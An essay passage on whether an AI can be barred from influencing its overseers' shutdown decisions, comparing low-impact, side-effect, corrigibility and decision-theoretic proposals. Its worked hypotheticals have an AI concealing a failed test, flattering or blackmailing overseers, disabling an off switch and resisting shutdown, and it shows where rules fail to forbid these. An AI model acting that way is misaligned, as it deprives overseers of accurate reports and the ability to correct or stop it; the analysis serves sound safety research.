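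The ranges could also be much wider than these. Kollin and colleagues discuss conscious unawareness, the state of someone who knows that there are relevant possibilities she hasn't thought of. She can add a catch-all possibility to her list but has no principled way to give it a probability, and they think this calls for a very wide set of probability functions. An AI that allowed for unknown quirks of its overseers would need a similarly wide set for nearly everything it did, which would be enough to paralyse it under the strict rule.

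### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Common sense suggests ignoring the part of a problem that leaves you clueless and deciding based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues develop this into a theory they call bracketing. In their donation case, bednets are worth 10 to a child with malaria, a granted wish is worth 1 to a sick child, and future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if you grant the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if you buy the bednets. The wish then has an expected total value of 6, while the bednets have anything from −60 to 15. If you ignore future generations, the bednets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so you should buy the bednets.

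They don't discuss shutdown, but their idea adapts to it if we treat each way an action might influence the overseers as they treat each beneficiary. In the case of the log, the AI would set aside the effects of openness and of harmless oddities, find no remaining shift in the probability of shutdown, and be free to choose. But the ban would forbid concealing the failed test. The AI knows that an unblemished record reassures people, and it is clueless only about whether they will find out. Once it sets discovery aside, a clear reduction in the probability of shutdown remains. This is an improvement on the permissive rule.

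The result depends on how the AI divides up the routes. Suppose two overseers, Ana and Ben, share an inbox. Whoever opens the report first will be pleased to have caught it, which lowers the shutdown probability by 0.04. The other will be annoyed at hearing the news second-hand, which raises the probability by 0.02. The AI has no idea who will open the report first. Each overseer's reaction might shift the probability by anything from −0.04 to +0.02, so an AI that considered the reactions one at a time would count neither. But it knows for certain that together they lower the probability by 0.02.

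Kollin and colleagues rejected the simpler version of their theory, bottom-up bracketing, because of a case with this structure. In that version, you remove each beneficiary about whom you are clueless and add up the effects on the rest, which can lead you to choose an option that is worse in total however things turn out. In the version they prefer, top-down bracketing, you find the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear and follow those comparisons if they don't conflict. Here you would keep Ana and Ben together and so count the reduction of 0.02.

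Critics mostly object that such theories can rank options in a circle, with *b* above *a*, *c* above *b* and *a* above *c*. Someone with these rankings might pay for a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off than when she started. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that first rules out such plans. The influence ban largely avoids the problem because it compares every action with the same baseline and doesn't need to rank the actions against each other. Kollin and colleagues also admit a weakness that matters more here: their rule for sequences may not always recommend gathering information that would make someone less clueless, even when it intuitively should.

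### Chaos as low impact

Researchers have applied a similar idea to an AI's effects on the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want an AI to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without changing much else. They give it the score

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the goal, *R* measures the AI's impact and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. They put a ceiling on *u* but not on *R*, so success can't pay for unlimited impact. Although this is a penalty and not an absolute ban, it meets the same obstacle, because everything the AI does or fails to do changes the future in some way.

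Their answer is that a difference has low impact if it disappears into a chaotic process. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't think the breakfast should count as high impact, since many other trifles could have swung so close an election. They want to count only the changes that someone could have predicted.

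One way to measure how much an AI changes the world is to describe the world by millions or billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then compares how probable each combination of values is if it is turned on and if it isn't. One version of the measure, *R*, is the largest difference it finds. If turning the AI on raised the probability of some combination from 0.0010 to 0.0012, *R* would be at least 0.0002. The features don't need to be measured accurately, because they are meant to be so numerous and varied that an AI couldn't take over the world without changing some of them.

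The ban on shifting credence resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's impact measure applied to a single coarse feature, whether the overseers shut the AI down. Their baseline doesn't carry over, though, because it is a world in which the AI never came on, and nobody can shut down an AI that isn't running. Designers would still have to choose another baseline, such as the null action or the overseers' forecast.

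### Why knowing more leaves the AI fewer options

Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations make their test easier to pass. If the AI can't predict a feature well, it will assign similar probabilities to that feature whether or not someone turns the AI on. The test is therefore harder to pass for an AI that forecasts better. The two count the effect of these limitations as an advantage, because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

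Suppose the AI choosing between the two wordings learns how the engineer's phone cuts messages short, and so discovers that the first wording would get it shut down and the second would not. Its credence in shutdown becomes 1 for the first wording and 0 for the second. The shifts from the forecast of 0.10 are +0.90 and −0.10, so the strict ban now forbids both reports, though it permitted them before the AI learned this. The AI could still comply by running a script that sends the first wording with a probability of 0.10 and the second with a probability of 0.90. This would keep its credence in shutdown at 0.10, but only by making the overseers' decision depend on chance.

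An AI that wants to do useful work therefore has a reason not to learn about its overseers. Suppose sending a report is worth 10, and there is a 0.5 probability that reading the engineer's messages would reveal something like the quirk of her phone. If the AI leaves them unread, it can send the report and gain 10. If it reads them, there is only a 0.5 probability that it will still be allowed to send the report, so its expected gain is 5 (leaving lotteries aside). Free information doesn't normally make decision-makers worse off by their own estimate, because they can ignore it. Under the ban, the AI can't ignore it, because the information changes what the AI is allowed to do.

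Designers could try to remove the reward for ignorance by extending the ban to effects the AI could easily have found out about. But to comply, the AI would have to study its overseers closely enough to know which of its phrases, delays and omissions affect whether they shut it down, which is the same knowledge it would need to manipulate them.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest that the AI estimate how much its presence would change the predictions of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power who examines a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. This would stop the AI from using its own poor predictions as an excuse. But they recognise that such a reasoner might always be able to detect that the AI had existed, however little it did, so they consider measuring how much of the evidence the reasoner would need before the odds reached about ten to one. This measures impact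 by degree, which suits a penalty, but a strict ban would need a cut-off.

### Influence through good work

Even if designers solved all these problems, the AI would still foresee the ordinary effects of its work. It can easily predict that people will be happier with working software than with broken software. In the original Friday review, it can foresee that the accurate report and the repair would each lower the shutdown probability below the forecast, so the ban still forbids both.

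Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same problem for impact in general. The obvious way to use a low-impact AI is to start with a very large *μ*, at which it does nothing, and lower the value until it does something useful. They warn that the AI might already be dangerous at the first value where it acts. They also doubt that a safe value always exists, because people may report and discuss the fact that the AI did anything at all, and the AI may be able to predict the results. It would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

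They suggest exempting the AI's output. The AI may affect the world through its message but in no other way, so it can't secretly copy itself elsewhere while it answers a question. They acknowledge that this does nothing to make the message itself safe. That is a serious limitation for the influence ban. The accurate report and the report that conceals the failed test both influence the overseers through their contents, so the exemption would cover both.

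A narrower exemption covers only a result that people have announced. If an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, for example, it compares the world in which its choice did best with a world in which a randomly chosen stock happened to do best. The AI may make the good result more likely, but everything else should look as it would have after a lucky guess. For the software fault, the matching announcement might be that an independent engineer has confirmed the repair. But the overseers also care who made the repair. If the shutdown probability is 0.06 after the AI fixes the fault and 0.25 after a human colleague fixes it while the AI sits idle, the shift is still −0.19 even when both repairs are equally good. Armstrong and Levinstein can avoid this in their setting by hiding from people whether the AI is switched on, but overseers reviewing an AI have to know what it did.

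Armstrong and Levinstein's most ingenious proposal changes what the AI assumes. An asteroid is approaching, and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each cares only about what happens if the other is switched off, in which case the laser will miss and its own coordinate will have little effect. Both therefore give the right answer, and together they deflect the asteroid. Designers could similarly have an AI judge its influence as if nobody would ever read its reports. It would then foresee no influence from an accurate report, but it would foresee none from a deceptive one either. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their version fails if the AIs can move around and see that the other is active, because they then have to invent complicated explanations for what they observe. An AI that reports to the same people every Friday would soon have the same problem, because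 it would have to explain their replies while assuming that nobody reads its reports.

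## Does it help to compare actions with each other instead of with zero influence?

A driver can't avoid every risk to pedestrians, but she can take the safer of two roads. If nothing an AI does has exactly zero influence on whether its overseers shut it down, designers could likewise compare its options with each other. They could do this in at least three ways:

- A *least-influence rule* permits only the option with the smallest shift in shutdown probability.
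- A *margin rule* permits every option whose shift is within some margin of the smallest.
- A *no-waste rule* rejects an option only if another is at least as valuable and has a smaller shift.

To try them on the Friday review, suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to the overseers, the plain report 10, the repair 50 and the report that conceals the failed test 5. The margin is 0.04.

| Rule | Permitted, measuring from the null action (0.30) | Permitted, measuring from the forecast (0.12) |
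|---|---|---|
| Least influence | Nothing | Plain report |
| Margin | Nothing | Plain report, repair |
| No waste | Nothing, plain report, repair | Plain report, repair |

The least-influence rule is the same as the earlier smallest-shift rule and gives the same results. The margin rule resembles a fixed tolerance, except that it always permits at least one action. Like a fixed tolerance, it can't permit repairing the serious fault without also permitting concealment.

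The no-waste rule gives a sensible answer with both baselines, but only because concealment is worth so little here. Suppose hiding the failed test lets the AI release a new feature on time, which makes concealment worth 60. No other option is as valuable, so the rule permits it, and the AI picks it. The rule always permits the most valuable option, unless another is equally valuable and has less influence. An AI that picks the most valuable permitted option will therefore do what it would have done without the rule, except in a tie. Value now takes lexical priority over influence, which reverses the order in the ban. The rule would stop an AI from adding flattery that served no purpose, but not from manipulating its overseers for a gain.

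### Which of two actions interferes?

All three rules still need a baseline. The shutdown probability is 0.10 after the plain report and 0.06 after the repair, but we can't tell from the 0.04 gap whether the repair lowers the probability or the report raises it. The report has the smaller shift if the baseline is above 0.08, and the repair does if it is below.

Designers might try to take the baseline from the available options, for example by using the one with the middle shutdown probability. But the baseline would then depend on how many versions of each option they list. If the AI could conceal the test in four slightly different ways, each with a shutdown probability of 0.02, there would be seven options, and the middle one would be a concealment, so concealing the test would count as a shift of zero.

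Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

*r* − *βd*,

which, like Armstrong and Levinstein's score, subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward for the task. Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline. They chose a penalty because a ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from ever making an omelette, however much people wanted one. With a suitable *β*, the agent will break eggs but walk around the vase.

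Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0),

where *n* is the number of possible states and *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. Suppose there are 100 states, and pushing a box sideways puts 5 of them out of reach while pushing it into a corner puts 40 out of reach. The penalties are 0.05 and 0.40. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would give both pushes the maximum penalty of 1. In a test with such a box, agents using the simpler measure took the short route and pushed it into the corner, whereas agents using relative reachability took the longer, safer route.

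Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a more general measure called attainable utility preservation. It asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(null action)|,

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* after doing *a*. Surprisingly, the other goals can be random. In their small grid-based games, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful, probably because a broken vase or a blocked path interferes with many goals at once.

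### Three baselines from the side-effect tests

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the state of the world when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it would change the world irreversibly. For shutdown, the starting state would be the shutdown probability when the AI began work, say 0.12. If the overseers later read about a failure in a similar system and the probability rose to 0.40, the AI could return to its baseline only by persuading them to change their minds.

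The *inaction* baseline is how the world would be if the agent had never done anything. This solved the sushi problem but caused another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Under most of the penalties, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An AI that has worked well for six months has the same kind of reason to spoil some of its work. Its overseers would probably have shut it down if it had done nothing for that long, so its good record counts as a large shift in its shutdown probability, which spoiling some work would offset.

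Turner and colleagues therefore introduced *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed both conveyor-belt tests with this baseline. They say it is meant to account for people who keep responding to the agent, as overseers do. In the Friday review, this baseline is the null action, so the strict ban would still leave the AI idle.

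Stepwise inaction also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing and so gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, suppose an engineer switches off any system that goes silent, so the null action has a shutdown probability of 0.98. If deleting the customers' database has the same shutdown probability, its shift is zero and the ban permits it.

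These researchers also tested how agents respond to shutdown. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases, because an agent that escapes shutdown can pursue every goal better than one that has been switched off. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for decreases in reachability or attainable utility disabled an off switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone.

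Even so, the version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model of its environment failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. If the agent's only other goal is to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1, whereas a comparison with being off would give a penalty of about 250 at the setting they used. They suggest comparing outcomes over several steps instead.

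The agent could not persuade anyone not to use the switch in any of these tests. The penalties could also paralyse the agent. Reaching the goal ended the game, and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so when Turner and colleagues set the penalty's weight above 1, the agent never finished its task.

### What came after the grid games

Such small games provided little evidence about complicated environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests, with changing patterns based on Conway's Game of Life, and described side effects as a large unsolved problem. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. By preserving its ability to pursue just one random goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

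A recent successor is meant for agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have designers choose a cautious default action for each situation, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several automated overseers, which can be weaker models or simple checks, score each action the agent might take. The penalty, Δ, is the total difference between those scores and the scores for the default. The agent picks the action with the highest value of *U* − *λ*Δ, where *U* is its own estimate of how good the action is. After each action, *λ* changes by

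*η*(*ℓ* − *α*),

where *ℓ* is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, *α* is the average level of harm the designers accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.1, a full violation raises *λ* by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel one violation. In coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to the targets.

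This replaces a guess about the right weight with a method for adjusting it. But the adjustments depend only on harm that somebody observes. If the AI successfully concealed a failed test, the method would count the action as harmless and relax the penalty. The method also allows some violations by design, because if designers set *α* to zero, *λ* could never fall, and repeated violations would eventually make the agent always choose the default.

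A chosen default is useful for the influence ban because it needn't be silence. In the Friday review, designers could choose the plain, accurate report, which makes the baseline 0.10. The report then has a shift of zero, the repair −0.04, concealment −0.08 and doing nothing +0.20. A margin of 0.04 permits the report and the repair but not concealment. The report seems the best baseline so far, because it is what the overseers are entitled to expect from the AI.

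Comparing actions with each other still causes problems when the AI has unusually good news. Suppose that an accurate report of the serious fault would by itself lower the shutdown probability to 0.04. Compared with that report, the repair would shift the probability by −0.03, to 0.01, while concealing the failed test would shift it by only −0.02, to 0.02. The shutdown probability alone doesn't show whether trust in the AI is deserved.

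### Protecting the quality of the decision

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt take a different approach in *Human Control*. They don't require the AI to leave the probability of a shutdown instruction where it was. They set three conditions that concern whether people make a good decision and whether the AI follows it:

- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down whenever people tell it to.
- *Vigilance*: people tell it to shut down whenever, given the information they have, they can expect to do worse by letting it run.
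- *Caution*: people can expect shutting it down to leave them no worse off than some neutral level, which counts as zero.

The AI has to ensure that its overseers are vigilant, meaning that they shut it down whenever letting it run would be worse than shutdown. They may also shut it down when they don't need to. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions never leaves people with a negative expected result. The caution condition ensures that shutdown is worth at least zero, and vigilant overseers let the AI run only when that is at least as good as shutdown.

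Suppose a test fails every week, and in 8 per cent of weeks the failure points to a dangerous defect, which the overseers would find if they knew about the test. Running the AI for another week is worth 10 without a defect and −200 with one, and shutting it down is worth 0. If the AI reports accurately, the overseers shut it down in the 8 per cent of weeks when they should, and needlessly in another 2 per cent, which gives the shutdown probability of 0.10. If it always conceals the test, only the needless shutdowns remain. The expected value of letting it run is then

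0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 200 = −6.8,

so vigilant overseers would shut it down every week. They don't, because they trust the clean record. Concealment therefore violates the vigilance condition, while an accurate report doesn't, however much it changes their decision.

The caution condition closes a loophole. Suppose the AI made itself the only thing keeping the company's payments running, so that shutting it down would cause a loss of 50. Letting it run, at −6.8, would then be better than shutting it down, so vigilant overseers could leave it on.

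Carey and Everitt write that an AI meeting their conditions can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. Their definition seems weaker than that, because overseers can satisfy it by deciding well on the information they have, even if the AI has limited that information. If the harm from the defect were only 40, the expected value of letting the concealing AI run would be 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 40 = +6. The overseers would be right to let it run given what they knew, so they would count as vigilant even though the AI had hidden the test from them. Designers could fix this by judging the decision against what the AI knows, or by directly requiring accurate reports.

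Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the conditions also allow some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the overall result was good enough that they had no reason to shut it down.

The conditions are also hard to use as a rule because vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the people concerned. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who could write that down accurately could build an AI to pursue it, and would have much less need for shutdown instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of people, or using attainable utility preservation to encourage caution.

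The other obstacle is that the AI must ensure vigilance with probability 1. If its choice of words on Monday might lead, through a series of accidents, to a tired overseer missing a warning on Friday, it fails this requirement. Doing nothing on Monday carries a similar risk, so a strict version of the rule might permit no action at all. Carey and Everitt call the requirement strict and leave the question of what would be close enough to future work. Allowing a tolerance is less harmful here than in the influence ban, because an accurate report makes the overseers more likely to decide well and so doesn't need an exemption.

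### Ranking several safety objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) divides the problem among five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. It measures side effects with a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything.

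The ranking that Nayebi calls lexicographic is a weighted sum in which the weights differ enough for the higher objectives to take priority. For side effects to take priority over the task, for example, their weight must be more than 2*B*/*c* times the weight of the task, where *B* is the most the task can gain or lose and *c* is the smallest possible penalty above zero. If *B* is 1, the weight must be more than 200 times as large when *c* is 0.01, and more than two billion times as large when *c* is one billionth. The proof relies on the penalty having only a finite number of possible values, so that there is a smallest one above zero.

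Shifts in shutdown probability can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight would guarantee that they always took priority. True lexical priority would guarantee this, but then a shift of one billionth could determine which action the AI chooses. Nayebi's top objective avoids the problem because it has no small differences in score. The AI scores +1 if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

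Nayebi's next objective protects the switch but not the decision to use it. An AI that reassures its overseers leaves the switch working, so this objective doesn't penalize it. The design avoids paralysis this way, but other objectives then have to prevent manipulation. Truthfulness rules out lies, but as he notes, a truthful message can omit crucial information. In the last step of his proof, the AI considers the truthful messages with the smallest side effects and picks the one that best serves its task, given the person's likely reply.

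Suppose the AI has repaired the fault, and it scores 1 on its task if it keeps running and 0 if the overseers shut it down. The statement "I have repaired the fault" is true, and leaving out the failed test lowers the shutdown probability from 0.06 to 0.02, which raises the expected score from 0.94 to 0.98. The AI will leave out the failed test unless the side-effect measure penalises this or the task score accounts for the danger that the omission hides.

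Nayebi's extension of the design to long tasks adds a condition much closer to the influence ban. Each action raises a measure of lost human control by an amount the designers choose, and no action may raise it more than doing nothing would. If designers assigned ordinary work even a slightly higher amount than inaction, inaction would be the AI's only option. They would have to assign useful work exactly the same amount as inaction, or allow actions to exceed that amount by some tolerance.

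### Comparing a risky option with a safe one

The philosopher Christian Tarsney also wants to make an absolute duty workable by comparing options. Absolutists who rely on a risk threshold have struggled to say why the threshold should be one number instead of another. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but both give the same chance of at least $1, and only the first gives a chance of $2.

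Tarsney imagines that he has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If there is a 0.5 probability that he promised, painting dominates:

| Probability of an outcome at least as good as… | Painting | Game |
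|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting without having promised (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Seeing the game without having promised (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

If the probability is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 0.49 chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 0.5. It can be lower if he is unsure how much he would enjoy the game. For example, if his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10, the threshold is 0.4.

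Now suppose the duty is not to change the overseers' decision, and doing nothing counts as the safe option. Concealing the failed test lowers the shutdown probability from 0.30 to 0.02. The probability that concealment changes the decision is between 0.28, if it only ever prevents shutdowns, and 0.32, if every shutdown that follows it would have been avoided by doing nothing. This is below 0.5, so the argument permits concealment along with the report and the repair. The argument can forbid an action only if the shutdown probabilities for that action and for doing nothing add up to at least 0.5, so it would let an AI manipulate its overseers whenever they were unlikely to shut it down either way.

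Tarsney recognises that 0.5 is far too lenient for serious duties. A judge shouldn't ignore a 0.49 probability that the defendant is innocent. He replies that dominance sets only a minimum standard, and absolutists can add stricter requirements for other reasons. He also says that dominance can produce a threshold arbitrarily close to zero when an agent is uncertain enough about the background to her choice. But a lower threshold wouldn't help the AI. The report has at least a 0.20 probability of changing the decision, so any threshold low enough to forbid concealment by a comfortable margin would also forbid the report.

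The argument would work better with a duty not to deceive the overseers. The accurate report would carry almost no risk of violating that duty, and concealment would almost certainly violate it, so the comparison would give the right answer at nearly any threshold.

### When the list of options decides what is permitted

If options are compared with each other, whether one is permissible depends on which others are available. Under the margin rule, with shifts measured from the forecast and a margin of 0.04, the AI may not conceal the failed test because the plain report has a shift of only 0.02, which sets the limit at 0.06. If the AI has no time to write a plain report, the smallest remaining shift is 0.06, for the repair. The limit rises to 0.10, and concealment becomes permissible. Adding a useless option can make a permissible action impermissible. If the AI could also send an unreadable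 file that would leave the shutdown probability at exactly 0.12, the smallest shift would be zero, the limit would fall to 0.04, and the rule would forbid the repair.

A defender can reply that this kind of dependence is often reasonable. A doctor may give a patient a risky drug if it is the only treatment that could save him, but not if a safer one is available. However, this reply works only when the extra option is a serious alternative, like the safer drug, which also cures the patient. The unreadable file is not a serious alternative because it does nothing for the overseers.

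An AI that would gain from concealing the test could also exploit the rule by spending the week on other work until it had no time for a plain report. Designers could prevent this by comparing whole plans instead of single actions, so that running out of time and then concealing the test is compared with reporting accurately. But an AI has an enormous number of possible plans, and some of them will leave the shutdown probability almost exactly at the baseline. For example, one plan might combine an accurate report with just enough irritating complaints to cancel its effect. The smallest shift is then close to zero, so the margin rule is no different from a fixed tolerance. This always happens when the null action is the baseline, because doing nothing then has a shift of exactly zero.

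Tarsney's view has a similar difficulty. He avoids the problem of accumulating risks by judging each choice separately, so in the case of the two skiers, an absolutist may shoot each one if the risk of killing an innocent person is low enough. If she can shoot them separately, she may also shoot both with a single bullet, since she is still making two choices. But if one bullet for both is her only way to shoot, she has a single choice, and its combined risk may be too high. Whether she may fire that bullet can therefore depend on whether she could also have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive but thinks absolutists have no better solution.

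The same would be true of an AI that reports on two systems with separate reviews. Suppose each report has a 0.3 probability of changing its own review. The probability that at least one review changes is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, above Tarsney's threshold of 0.5. The AI could therefore send both reports in one email only if it could also have sent them in two separate emails.

The opposite problem occurs when every available option is bad, because a comparative rule has to permit at least one. If the AI could only conceal the failed test or blackmail an overseer, concealment would shift the shutdown probability by 0.10 from the forecast, and blackmail would shift it by 0.11, leaving it at 0.01. The least-influence rule would require concealment, and the margin rule would permit both.

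Designers can make such lists rare by guaranteeing an acceptable option. Overman and Bayati always include the default among the actions their agent considers, and Nayebi's agent can normally wait for approval. For the Friday review, the guaranteed option could be the plain, accurate report. If that report is also the baseline, its shift is always zero, so the AI may send it regardless of the other options. But under the strict ban, the AI still couldn't repair the fault if the repair would reassure the overseers more than the report alone would.

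## Is it enough that the AI does not aim at changing its chance of shutdown?

An AI that sends an accurate report because its overseers need one will also reassure them, but that isn't why it sends the report. An AI that hides a failed test to stay switched on is trying to change their decision. The influence ban treats the two alike because both shift the shutdown probability. Thornley's second requirement is narrower because it forbids only *trying* to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Read this way, it allows any side effect on shutdown.

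A rule against aiming to change the chance of shutdown still permits good work that the AI foresees will please its overseers, whereas a ban on foreseeably changing that chance would forbid it.

### Intending and foreseeing

The doctrine of double effect, one reply to the paralysis argument, depends on the same distinction. In a standard example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do if the effect would not occur. If the civilians had left town, the first pilot would still bomb the factory and the second would turn back.

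Similarly, suppose the overseers had already irrevocably decided whether to shut the AI down on Friday. An AI that reports the failed test to inform them would still report it, but one that hides the test only to survive would no longer have a reason to hide it.

Sergio Tenenbaum gives another reason to look at what the agent is doing. His *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) rejects the assumption that a duty under risk is just the same duty under certainty with its value multiplied by a probability. He argues that prohibitions govern actions, not the probabilities of outcomes, and that an agent who can't know what she will bring about chooses among different actions than one who can. For example, someone on the way to the supermarket is driving, not killing pedestrians to the extent of one in a million. Similarly, an AI that sends an accurate report is informing its overseers, even if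 the report has a 0.20 probability of changing their decision.

A rule against aiming to change the chance of shutdown matches the ordinary idea of interference better than the formula for *s*(*a*) does. But careless drivers do wrong without aiming to hurt anyone, so we would need a second rule against carelessness. Someone would also have to determine what the AI is aiming at. We can ask a person what she is trying to do, but an AI's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The formal proposals try to avoid this problem by designing an agent that gains nothing from its effect on shutdown.

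### Why ordinary preferences lead to trying

Thornley's first theorem shows how little it takes for an agent to start trying. The setting is his model with the options Leave, Prevent and Cause, where the agent's choice affects the probability of a press but not what follows if a press occurs or doesn't. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
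- It looks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It doesn't mind probability moving between two prospects if it is indifferent between them.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first.

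An agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Suppose the button stays unpressed with a probability of 0.7 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.9 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.4 if it tries to cause one. If the agent prefers the outcome without a press even slightly, the last assumption makes trying to prevent one the most attractive option. By Thornley's third theorem, even minimally patient agents will sometimes sacrifice part of their goal now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

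Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request likewise changes an agent's situation. The request is evidence that people may have noticed a danger, and an agent that cares about their wishes will prefer not to tamper with the button once they have asked it to stop. The third assumption then fails. He is right that we can learn little about such agents from the theorem. But much of the influence at issue here happens before any request, and an agent that kept people from ever wanting to make one would still count as obedient.

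### Thornley's remedy

Ordinary indifference between an early shutdown and a late one is the obvious remedy, but it is fragile because a small improvement to either outcome ends it. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in each. If it can rank any two outcomes as better, worse or exactly equal, it can be indifferent between at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If it is indifferent between 4 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, then it prefers a long run with 4 facts to that short run, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

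Thornley therefore drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair. A *history* here is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. His remedy has four steps.

First, designers train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but has no preference between any long run and any short one, however many facts each contains. "No preference" here describes the agent's behaviour, which is to choose at random when it has to pick between the two.

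The lack of preference extends to gambles, so the agent has no preference between a gamble that can end only in short runs and one that can end only in long runs.

The third step is that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift probability between prospects if it has no preference between them. If a spinning wheel decides your ice cream flavour and you have no preference between the options, you won't bribe the shop to rig the wheel. Likewise, the agent won't give up a single fact to make a long run more likely.

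Finally, the agent needs a way to choose when one option is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that it picks the option with the highest total

Σ *w*ₜ *u*(*a* | *t*),

where *u*(*a* | *t*) measures how well things go if the agent does *a* and shutdown comes at time *t*. The weights *w*ₜ reflect how the designers set the scale of *u* for each time, and they are the same for every action. An ordinary maximiser would use the probability of each shutdown time given the action, and could raise its total by changing that probability. A neutral agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

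In one choice from the Friday review, the AI could be shut down either this Friday or at some later date. The designers set the weights for these two times at 0.12 and 0.88, to match the overseers' forecast.

| What the AI does | Shutdown probability on Friday | Worth if shutdown comes on Friday | Worth if it comes later | Expected worth | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a plain report | 0.10 | 10 | 50 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
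| Repairs the fault and reports | 0.06 | 50 | 90 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| Does the same, but spends an hour hiding the failed test | 0.02 | 49 | 89 | 88.2 | 84.2 |

The neutral AI repairs the fault and reports honestly. It would do the same if the repair alarmed the overseers and raised the shutdown probability to 0.40, because its score wouldn't change. It neither rules out nor prefers an option because of a difference in shutdown probability. Hiding the test raises the expected worth to 88.2, but only because the AI becomes more likely to avoid being shut down on Friday. The neutral score excludes that gain but includes the loss from the wasted hour.

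### When every option leaves every shutdown time possible

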